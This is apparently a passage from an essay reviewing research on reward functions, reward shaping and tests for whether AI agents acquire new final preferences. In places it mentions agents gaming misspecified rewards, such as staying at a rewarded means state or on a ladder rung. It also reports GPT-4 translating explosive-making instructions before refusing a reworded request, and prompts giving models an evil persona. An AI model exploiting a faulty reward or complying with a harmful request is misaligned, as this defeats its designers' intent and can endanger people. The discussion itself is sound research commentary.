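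A means can also become an end because of a mistake in the reward function. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much harm a small mistake of this kind can do. Their example has three states:

| State | True reward per step | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | A move succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ |
| Means | −1 | The agent can stay or move on to the end |
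| End | $M$ | The agent returns to the common state |

Suppose $M$ is 20 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, so the agent waits an average of 100 steps in the common state. If it always tries to move on, its average reward is

$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon} = \frac{0.01 \times 19}{1.02} \approx 0.19$$

Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under the faulty reward, an agent that keeps going round averages about 0.21 per step, while one that stays at the means averages 1. The best policy is therefore to stay there forever, which gives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. The faulty reward for the end is still 20 times the reward for the means, but the agent can collect the smaller reward at every step and can reach the end only rarely.

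The paper proves that, in this example, even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst result when $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. It also explains how the mistake can arise when a system learns a reward function from people's choices. People choose a step partly because of what it will lead to, but a standard method can produce a reward function that rewards the step itself. Marklund and colleagues give an example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

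That agent was pursuing a reward for the ladder that was already in its reward function, so it didn't develop a new preference through experience. The keys-and-chests result is closer to functional autonomy because the reward function in that experiment never rewarded keys.

### The reward hypothesis

A sceptic could fall back on a more general claim, the *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out when it is true.

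They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. Because outcomes can be uncertain, the ranking also covers lotteries, which give different histories with known probabilities. They then prove that a reward function can represent the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent |
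| Transitivity | If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same first step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 |

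Under these conditions, the value $u$ of a history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is its discount factor. For example, if the first step earns 2, has a discount factor of 0.9, and the rest of the history is worth 10, the whole history is worth 11.

The fifth condition, that a first step can weaken a preference but can't reverse it, matters most for changing preferences. Suppose a robot ranks a visit to the television above a visit to the key, but after an hour of television ranks them the other way round. No reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can represent this reversal.

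A reward that depends on the whole history can. Bowling and colleagues note that if a ranking meets only the first four conditions, the reward for each step can simply be the amount that the step adds to the value of the history so far:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

A sceptic can't show that an agent's preferences stayed the same just by finding one fixed reward function that fits its whole life, because such a function is too easy to find. For example, one function could reward a robot for watching television during its first thousand steps and for fetching keys afterwards. The function is fixed, but most people would say that the robot's tastes have changed.

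### Goals that can't be compared

The other conditions are also open to dispute. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question completeness in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, although Abel helped prove the theorem. Some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common measure. The same could be true of concrete experiences, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast.

Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. If someone is indifferent between two jobs, a slightly higher salary for one should settle the choice, but if the jobs are incomparable, it may not. A reward function can represent indifference by giving both options the same value, but it can't represent incomparability. Abel and colleagues want researchers to know what kinds of goal reward functions exclude and to consider other ways of describing goals, though they don't reject reward functions.

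Goals with hard limits can also violate independence and continuity, according to Bowling and colleagues. For example, an autonomous taxi might have to save as much time as possible while keeping its expected risk below a fixed level. They also respond to the objection that people often choose irrationally. The theorem, they say, is about the goal a person has, not how well the person pursues it.

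If an agent had incomparable goals, they couldn't all be means to one quantity, and the sceptic's second premise would fail. But this objection doesn't apply to CURIOUS, because its formula gives every kind of goal a number on the same scale.

### Describing and causing

A reward function can describe an agent's behaviour perfectly without having played any part in producing it. Suppose an engineer gives the robot in the grid a list of twelve moves that take it to the key and then through the door. The robot behaves exactly like one that maximises the reward for the door, but it has never received a reward and has no record of one.

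The same problem arises outside computing. *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and living cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. If an observer only has to identify a preferred state to call something an agent, the term no longer distinguishes between them.

Langosco and colleagues use a stricter comparison. They ask how probable the observed behaviour $\tau$ would be if the system were an agent with some reward, and how probable it would be if it were a "device" following a policy that nobody had optimised. They count the system as goal-directed if, on average,

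$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

If the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.001, for instance, the agent description would fit 20 times better. This comparison can rule out a system that moves at random, but the robot with the list would probably pass, because it takes the same route a reward-maximising agent would.

When an agent has learned by reinforcement, the reward certainly helped to produce its policy, because the algorithm used the reward to update the network. Whether anything in the finished network represents that reward and guides the agent's choices is a separate question, and the answer may differ between parts of the network. Langosco and colleagues found that in CoinRun, the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

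### One behaviour, many rewards

Several reward functions can also lead to the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds extra rewards to speed up learning. They found a form of extra reward that never changes which policy is best:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$, the *potential*, can be any function that gives each state a number. If the potential is 0 once an episode has ended, the extra rewards over the episode add up to

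$$\sum_t \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't affect the potential of its starting state, so the extra rewards don't favour any policy over another.

For the grid, let $\Phi$ be 0.5 when the robot has the key and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot gets an extra $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ for picking up the key. It loses 0.05 on each later move with the key and 0.5 when it goes through the door. The table compares this shaped reward with the original one and with a plain bonus for picking up the key.

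| | Door only | Shaped | Key bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Each later move with the key | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Going through the door with the key | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Going through the door without it, if unlocked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best route if the door is locked | Key, then door | Key, then door | Key, then door |
| Best route if the door is unlocked | Door | Door | Key, then door |

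With the door locked, all three reward functions have the same best policy. The shortest route gives a return of 0.31 under both the original and the shaped reward. If the robot picks up the key and then stands still forever, its return is 0 under both, because the small costs eventually cancel the 0.45.

When the door is unlocked, the robot with the key bonus can be identified by its route, because it earns about 0.75 by getting the key first and 0.73 by going straight to the door. The other two rewards still lead to the same best route as each other, and would do so however the grid was rearranged. Someone who read the shaped reward in the code might conclude that the robot values the key for its own sake, even though it will ignore the key once it has no use for it.

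Watching the robot learn may not help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that gets shaping rewards with one that gets none but whose initial estimates of future reward are higher or lower by the potential. He proves that both make the same updates and that, for a broad class of policies, they behave identically. An observer would therefore see the same behaviour from a robot that gets a reward for picking up the key and one that just starts out optimistic about the states in which it has the key.

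So behaviour alone can't confirm the sceptic's claim that an old reward still explains everything, or the opposite claim. But experiments that change the agent's circumstances, such as unlocking the door, can rule out some explanations.

### The self to which a goal belongs

So far we have taken for granted what the agent is. Sarkar (2026) argues in *The Tao of Agency* that defining the agent is the deepest problem with agents that generate their own goals. A goal has to belong to someone, so the agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. But an agent that is part of the world it acts on can be divided from that world in many equally valid ways, and each division defines a different candidate for the self.

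*Embedded Agency* (2019) had already explained that such agents are hard to analyse because they are smaller than their environment, are made of the same kinds of parts, and have no well-defined channels for input and output. Sarkar adds that being embedded in this way is necessary but not sufficient for an agent to be autotelic. He argues that the agent has to believe in its boundary to act, and to see past it to understand itself.

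Whether the sceptical argument works can depend on where the designer draws the boundary between agent and environment, even though the code stays the same. If CURIOUS is only the policy that moves the arm, the formula for choosing goals is part of its environment, and stacking is an instruction from outside. If the formula is part of the agent, stacking is a new means to learning progress. Gershman ran into the same problem, so he wanted a subjective function that doesn't depend on where the boundary is.

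OpenLife raises the same difficulty. The weights of sami's language model never changed, but the self-description in its files, which guided its choices, did. If those files are part of sami rather than part of its surroundings, a change of preference is at least possible.

Other recent papers propose different tests for when a goal is an agent's own:

- *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) requires goals and identity to be inside the system itself, not assembled through external scaffolding. Sami's text files would probably fail this test.
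- *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) asks whether anyone else keeps authority over how the agent pursues its goals, wherever the goals came from. Sami's goals would fail here too, because the researchers could stop the agent at any time.
- *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ties what matters to an agent to its need to maintain itself. By this standard, sami's attempts to earn money have a better claim than uro's music, at least until the daily allowance began.

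An agent could pass all three tests and still want its new goal only as a means. A person who takes up running to lose weight fully owns the goal of running, but may give it up after reaching the right weight. Although an agent has no unique boundary, once an observer has said which parts count as the agent, there can be a definite answer about whether that system's final preferences have changed. An observer who drew the boundary elsewhere might get a different answer.

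## Tests for a changed preference

Suppose a robot arm works at a table with coloured blocks, a drawer and a set of pegs. It picks its own goals, and over several weeks it has come to spend most of its time stacking red blocks. It may have sought learning progress all along and found that red stacks currently offer the most, or it may have acquired a final preference for red stacks. Here, the agent includes both the policy that moves the arm and the part that picks its goals.

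The two explanations fit everything the arm has done so far, but they predict different responses to a change in its circumstances.

| Change | If the arm seeks learning progress | If it wants red stacks |
|---|---|---|
| It masters the skill | It moves on | It keeps stacking |
| Stacking red blocks becomes more costly | It stops when something else offers more progress for the effort | It pays up to a limit that doesn't depend on progress |
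| The designer removes or reverses the reward for progress | It loses interest in red blocks, or avoids them | It keeps stacking, at least at first |
| Another activity offers the same progress | It divides its time | It stays with the red blocks |

### Letting the arm master the skill

This test only requires the experimenter to wait. Suppose the arm uses the selection rule from CURIOUS, with five possible goals and 10% of choices made at random. Once red stacking shows no progress and some other goal does, the rule picks red stacks only through its random choices, which is 2% of the time. An arm that still picks them most of the time is not following the rule.

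The result can mislead if the arm isn't improving at any other task. Suppose it can't yet do any of the other four tasks, so their measured progress is zero. It stacks red blocks successfully 99% of the time, and a single failure makes the two halves of its record differ slightly. Because the rule compares each goal's progress with the total, this small difference is enough for the arm to choose red stacks 92% of the time. The table therefore needs at least one other task that the arm is getting better at.

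Stopping is also ambiguous, because an arm that prefers red stacks may have enough of them, as a fed animal has enough food. The experimenter can check by knocking the stacks down. If the arm rebuilds them without having lost any skill, learning progress doesn't explain the rebuilding.

### Raising the cost

Psychologists have long measured how much an animal wants something by how hard it will work to get it. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) describe several methods in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*. In one, an animal has to respond 2 times for a reward, then 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the *break point* is where it gives up. In another, a barrier blocks the maze arm that holds the larger reward, and the experimenter records how often the animal climbs over it.

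Making a task require more effort tests a preference only if effort affects the agent's choices, and the CURIOUS rule has no term for effort. If the experimenter moves the red blocks to the far end of the table, an arm with this rule will fetch them as often as before. Heavier blocks could make it stack more, because the rule counts a drop in success as progress. An observer who saw the arm stack more as the task got harder might conclude that it strongly preferred stacking.

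Suppose instead that the arm compares progress per move. Stacking red blocks yields progress of 0.20, and the drawer yields 0.05 for ten moves. The arm should give up red blocks when a stack takes more than 40 moves. Once progress on red stacks falls to 0.05, it should give them up above ten moves. A preference for red stacks also has a break point, but there is no reason for mastery to lower it, so measuring the break point before and after mastery is more informative than measuring it once.

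### Helping across a desert

Mao and colleagues used a cost test to find out whether trained agents help others for the sake of helping. Their example is a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. If the volunteer goes home when the date leaves, impressing the date was probably the motive.

In the simulated world, a tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and fails 70% of the time when it tries to pick from a shrub. The tall agent can't see which fruit is yellow, so the short one has to signal. The researchers counted an act of help when the short agent failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall one picked and dropped it, and the short one ate it.

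The tall agent couldn't eat while crossing the desert between the red and yellow fruit, so a wider desert meant more time without food. The researchers trained agents on deserts up to 15 cells wide, then tested them on deserts up to 20 cells wide. The networks' weights were frozen during the tests, but the agents had a memory and could still adapt to widths they hadn't encountered in training.

The tall agent's reward included a penalty for getting ahead of its partner:

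$$r'_{\text{tall}} = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta \max(\tilde r_{\text{tall}} - \tilde r_{\text{short}},\, 0)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is a running total of recent rewards in which older ones count for less. If the totals are 4 and 0, the penalty is 3 when $\beta$ is 0.75 and 1 when $\beta$ is 0.25.

| Agent | $\beta$ | Help as the desert widened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | Consistently the most |
| B | 0.50 | Less than A |
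| C | 0.25 | None once the cost rose |

The order matches the strength of the concern the researchers had built in. This is some evidence that the test measures what it should, though they trained only one tall agent at each strength.

Agent A's helping doesn't show that it had a moral reason to help. An agent might ignore rising costs whatever it is doing, so for help to count as moral, Mao and colleagues require the agent to be relatively insensitive to the cost of helping but sensitive to the cost of morally neutral behaviour. They didn't test neutral behaviour, so they draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. They suspect that their agents would have failed, because if the short agent were absent, the tall ones probably wouldn't understand the difference and act differently.

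The red-block arm needs the same control. If it will also cross the whole table to put pegs in holes, its persistence with red blocks is only weak evidence that it prefers them.

### Removing or reversing the reward

A designer can set the reward for learning progress to zero or make it negative. The meaning of the result depends on how the arm picks its goals. If it calculates the CURIOUS formula before each episode, the change takes effect immediately, and an arm that was only following the formula will stop preferring red blocks without any further learning.

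If a trained network picks the goals, the reward affects its choices only through training. With the weights frozen, the network will keep picking red blocks whether it prefers them or was seeking progress, unless it has a memory that registers the change. With learning switched on, an arm that sought progress should gradually stop picking them, and a reversed reward should teach it to avoid whatever it is improving at. But the same training can also weaken a real preference, so a decline is weak evidence for either explanation. If the arm keeps picking red blocks, that is better evidence of a real preference when it has had long experience of the new reward and has tried the alternatives.

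Animal researchers have a similar test, *outcome devaluation*. In a typical version, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness away from the lever. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing delivers no food, so the rat can't learn anything new from the result. A rat that was pressing to get the food should now press less. Mao and colleagues cite work by Anthony Dickinson from 1985 for the underlying distinction between purposive actions, which stop when their outcome loses its value, and habits, which don't.

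A rat that keeps pressing the lever may therefore not want the food at all, because the sight of the lever can trigger the movement regardless of the result. Habits usually form through long practice, and the arm has had weeks of it.

The experimenter can test for a habit by putting the red blocks in the drawer. An arm repeating a movement will reach for the empty spot on the table. An arm with a goal should open the drawer, provided it knows the blocks are there and can work the handle. But opening the drawer would show only that red stacks are a goal, and the arm could still be pursuing that goal for the sake of progress.

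### Another route to the same reward

Suppose the experimenter adds a puzzle box that offers as much learning progress as the red blocks. If both show progress of 0.20 and the other four goals show none, the CURIOUS rule picks the box and the blocks about 47% of the time each. An arm that prefers red stacks should instead mostly ignore the box.

The arm may also ignore the box because it has no record of progress there, so the experimenter has to let it practise on the box before the comparison begins.

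In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if it would find another action just as good, provided that other action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of their examples, a man burns down his garage for the insurance and also destroys a neighbour's car. He would no longer want the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still want it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

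Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows, $\hat\pi$ an alternative and $U$ the agent's utility. In simplified form, the agent intends outcome $O$ if, for some alternative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{O \leftarrow O_\pi}\big]$$

The arrow means that the experimenter fixes $O$ at the value it would have had under $\pi$. The full definition allows several outcomes at once but includes only those needed for the inequality to hold, which excludes side effects such as the neighbour's car.

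The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were already there. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. An earlier causal definition of an instrumental goal, the *instrumental control incentive*, also requires such a path. An agent has this incentive if it would gain or lose from a choice that affected the outcome and nothing else.

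Suppose the arm values progress, and a finished red stack raises its progress score by 0.20. Stacking carries an effort penalty of 0.05, and resting carries none. Stacking then has a net value of 0.15, and it has the same net value if the arm instead wants stacks for their own sake and values each one at 0.20.

| What the experimenter guarantees | Value of resting if the arm wants progress | Value of resting if it wants red stacks |
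|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A red stack that counts in the arm's record | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The rise in the progress score, without a stack | 0.20 | 0 |

A stack is merely instrumental if it affects the arm's utility only through something else, such as progress. To test whether the arm wants the stack for itself or only for the progress, the experimenter can give it the progress without the stack. An arm that wants only progress will then stop stacking. Giving it a finished stack doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because the arm intends the stack under both. The table doesn't cover an arm that enjoys the act of stacking, which will continue whether the experimenter provides the stack or the progress.

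Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies only on behaviour, in which researchers fix the outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree under ideal conditions, where the agent always adapts in the best way and never changes its policy without a gain. When researchers put the coin right in front of the standard CoinRun agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

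In practice, an intervention meant to change only the outcome often changes other things too. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user. It more likely refused because the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

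### Watching an agent that is still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines when an observer can infer an agent's reward function from enough ordinary behaviour, without interventions, while the agent is still learning to maximise it. The observer sees each situation and action but no rewards.

The answer depends on what the observer can assume about the learner. A *no-regret* learner may make many mistakes, but its average loss per step relative to the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify good actions by guessing that the best action is the one the learner took last. When there is only one situation, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner's total loss over $T$ steps is at most $f(T)$, the loss from following these guesses is at most $1 + f(T)$. With $|S|$ situations, the bound is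 $|S| + f(T)$.

The observer can't recover the rest of the reward function. Suppose the arm always stacks red blocks. This is optimal if red stacks earn 1 and everything else earns 0, but also if every activity earns the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this ambiguity to prove that, for any inference method, there is a no-regret learner for which the error never shrinks on average, however long the observer watches. A small penalty for stacking red blocks would separate the two cases, because an arm that earns the same from every activity would do better by switching to another one.

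More is possible with a *Boltzmann* learner, which chooses better actions more often but still chooses the others. Its probability of taking action $a$ is proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R_t(a)}$, where $\hat R_t$ is its current estimate of the reward and $\beta$ measures how sharply it favours the better option. If its estimates approach the truth fast enough, the observer can work backwards from how often it takes each action:

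$$R(a) - R(b) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{\text{share of choices for } a}{\text{share of choices for } b}$$

If the arm chooses red blocks 70% of the time and pegs 10%, the difference in reward is about 1.95 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 0.97 when $\beta$ is 2. The observer therefore has to know $\beta$. The arm also has to try every activity. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error falls towards zero under these conditions. They offer only conjectures for a measure based on how closely the predicted choice probabilities match the true ones.

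All these results assume that the true reward never changes. Under that assumption, a rise in the arm's share of time on red blocks from 10% to 70% can only mean that the arm has learned more about a fixed reward. A model that allowed for change would have to distinguish a new reward from a better estimate of the old one, and both can produce the same rise. Reward shaping adds another ambiguity, since different rewards can lead to the same best policy.

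### Choices that language models repeat

Researchers usually offer a language-model agent many pairs of options and look for a ranking that predicts its choices, because the agent has no progress formula they can switch off.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the preferences of seven models over four sets of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. A single ranking for each model and set predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back.

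Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found less consistent preferences. They asked seven open models to choose between every pair of items in sets of 50, using four wordings and both orders. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even among choices with the same wording and order. In a test about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

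Several consistent rankings can produce such a cycle. Suppose a model uses each of these a third of the time:

- red blocks, then pegs, then the drawer
- pegs, then the drawer, then red blocks
- the drawer, then red blocks, then pegs

An agent that switches evenly among three rankings can pick red blocks over pegs, pegs over the drawer and the drawer over red blocks, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted models' choices better than a single ranking did, but they make no claim about what happens inside the models. Cycles of this kind also appeared when the models compared the populations of cities, so some of them may come from inconsistent knowledge rather than from values.

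If an agent starts choosing red blocks, another possible explanation is that it has had a mixture of rankings all along, including "red first", and now uses that one more often. If that shift lasted, whether to call it a new preference would be partly a matter of definition.

### Rewording, prices and effort

Rewording a question can change a model's answer. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) translated 18 dilemmas into English, which changed how often the eight models tested picked an option by about 20 percentage points on average. Each model reversed between two and six of its choices.

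If a model makes the same choice when the question is reworded, the wording probably didn't cause it. This doesn't show that the model wants the outcome for its own sake, or that the preference came from experience, since training may lead every fresh copy of the model to give the same answer. An unstable answer doesn't prove that the model has no preference, because its preference may depend on context. To show a changed preference, an agent has to give one stable answer before some experience and a different stable answer after it.

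*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) tested three Claude models as they moved among four virtual rooms. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had letters containing coding problems, repetitive chores or criticism of the model. After four letters, entry cost 20 coins for the favourite room, 10 each for the coding and chore rooms, and 2 for the criticism room. The models' behaviour generally matched their stated preferences, though more closely for some models and conditions than for others. The 20-coin price was fairly mild, because the agent's 200 coins would pay for ten visits to the favourite room, and it could read several letters on each visit. In a separate experiment, models answered a questionnaire about well-being, and changes as trivial as asking for a flower emoji after every word generally altered their answers.

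Zhou and Ackerman asked whether a model would work harder for an outcome it had ranked highly. They told the model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Other models then judged pairs of entries without being told what a win would fund.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
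| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and larger differences in ranking didn't raise it. The models could write better, since an instruction to try harder worked, but they didn't do so for the outcomes they had chosen when asked. They may not have believed in the sponsor, though the harmful outcomes did change their work. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and others, in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A test of the red-block agent should therefore measure what it does for red stacks as well as what it picks from a list.

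### Looking inside the model

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in a model's internal activity. They had two open models choose between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to give each task a score. They found a direction in the network's activity that predicted the scores, which they call the preference vector. On tasks that weren't used to find the vector, predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

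The vector also affects choices, at least in Gemma. Adding it to the model's activity for one task and subtracting it for the other could move the chance that the model chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the network can use this information when it chooses.

The vector's score shows what the model prefers now, but not whether that preference will last. If the prompt says "you adore cheese", the score for tasks about cheese rises along with the model's choices. If the prompt gives the model an evil persona, harmful tasks score higher than harmless ones, the reverse of the usual order. The vector also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference, such as whether an answer is good in the current context. An experimenter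 who saw a high score for red blocks couldn't tell from it whether the preference came from weeks of stacking or from one sentence in the prompt, or whether the agent wants the stacks for their own sake.

### Exchanging the notes

Suppose the agent stacking red blocks is a language model with a diary, and its weights and prompt have never changed. If it has acquired a preference, that preference is most likely in the diary. An experimenter could test this by giving the diary to fresh copies of the same model. The model has to be the same because different models responded differently to the same history in Szeider's study.

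Each copy would get the same prompt, which mentions neither blocks nor hobbies, the same table, and one hour with a fixed number of actions. Each would also get the same file of techniques, so that no copy preferred an activity merely because it was better at it. Only the diary would differ:

- the red-stacker's diary
- that diary without any plans or instructions for later sessions
- that diary without plans, but with an entry saying that the agent has mastered red stacks and has nothing left to learn from them
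- the diary of another copy that spent as long on pegs, also without plans
- the red-stacker's diary without plans and with "green" in place of "red", although no agent has ever favoured green blocks
- a blank diary

The experimenter would then make each block or peg for the recorded activity take 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 extra actions to fetch. With the blank diary, the extra actions would apply to red blocks. The extra fetching leaves fewer actions for everything else, so it matters to any agent that also has other goals. Testing 20 copies with each combination of six diaries and five numbers of extra actions would take 600 sessions. With 20 copies per combination, a share near one half has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the experiment could detect only large differences.

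| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Copies stack red blocks whatever the diary contains | A disposition of the model, or an effect of the prompt or the table |
| Red stacking stops when the plans are gone | The copies were following an old instruction |
| Red stacking stops when the diary reports mastery | The agent looks for things to learn, and red blocks were one of them |
| Copies persist with red blocks and pegs up to the same cost | The agent continues whatever its diary describes |
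| Red stacking survives without plans and after mastery, and up to a higher cost than pegs | A new final preference that the diary carries |

The last result would need two further checks. The red-stacker may have a use for its stacks, such as marking its way around the table, so the experimenter should supply another marker. The experimenter should also test whether the preference lasts by lowering the cost again after a period of high cost and letting the copies continue for several sessions with their own new notes. If they return to red blocks, the cost had suppressed the behaviour without removing the preference. Scoring effort would also help, and *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by combining task choices with response length and a judge's ratings.

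The green diary tests whether the experience of stacking mattered. If copies pursue green blocks as persistently as red ones, a description of an interest is enough to produce it, and weeks of actual stacking add nothing. The red-stacker could still have a preference, but its experience would have contributed only the text, which anyone could have written.

A copy might also stack red blocks because it is playing the character in the diary. Sacrifices and mastery don't rule this out, since a good performance would include the sacrifices such a character would make. The preference vector wouldn't settle it either, because a persona in the prompt changes both the vector and the choices.
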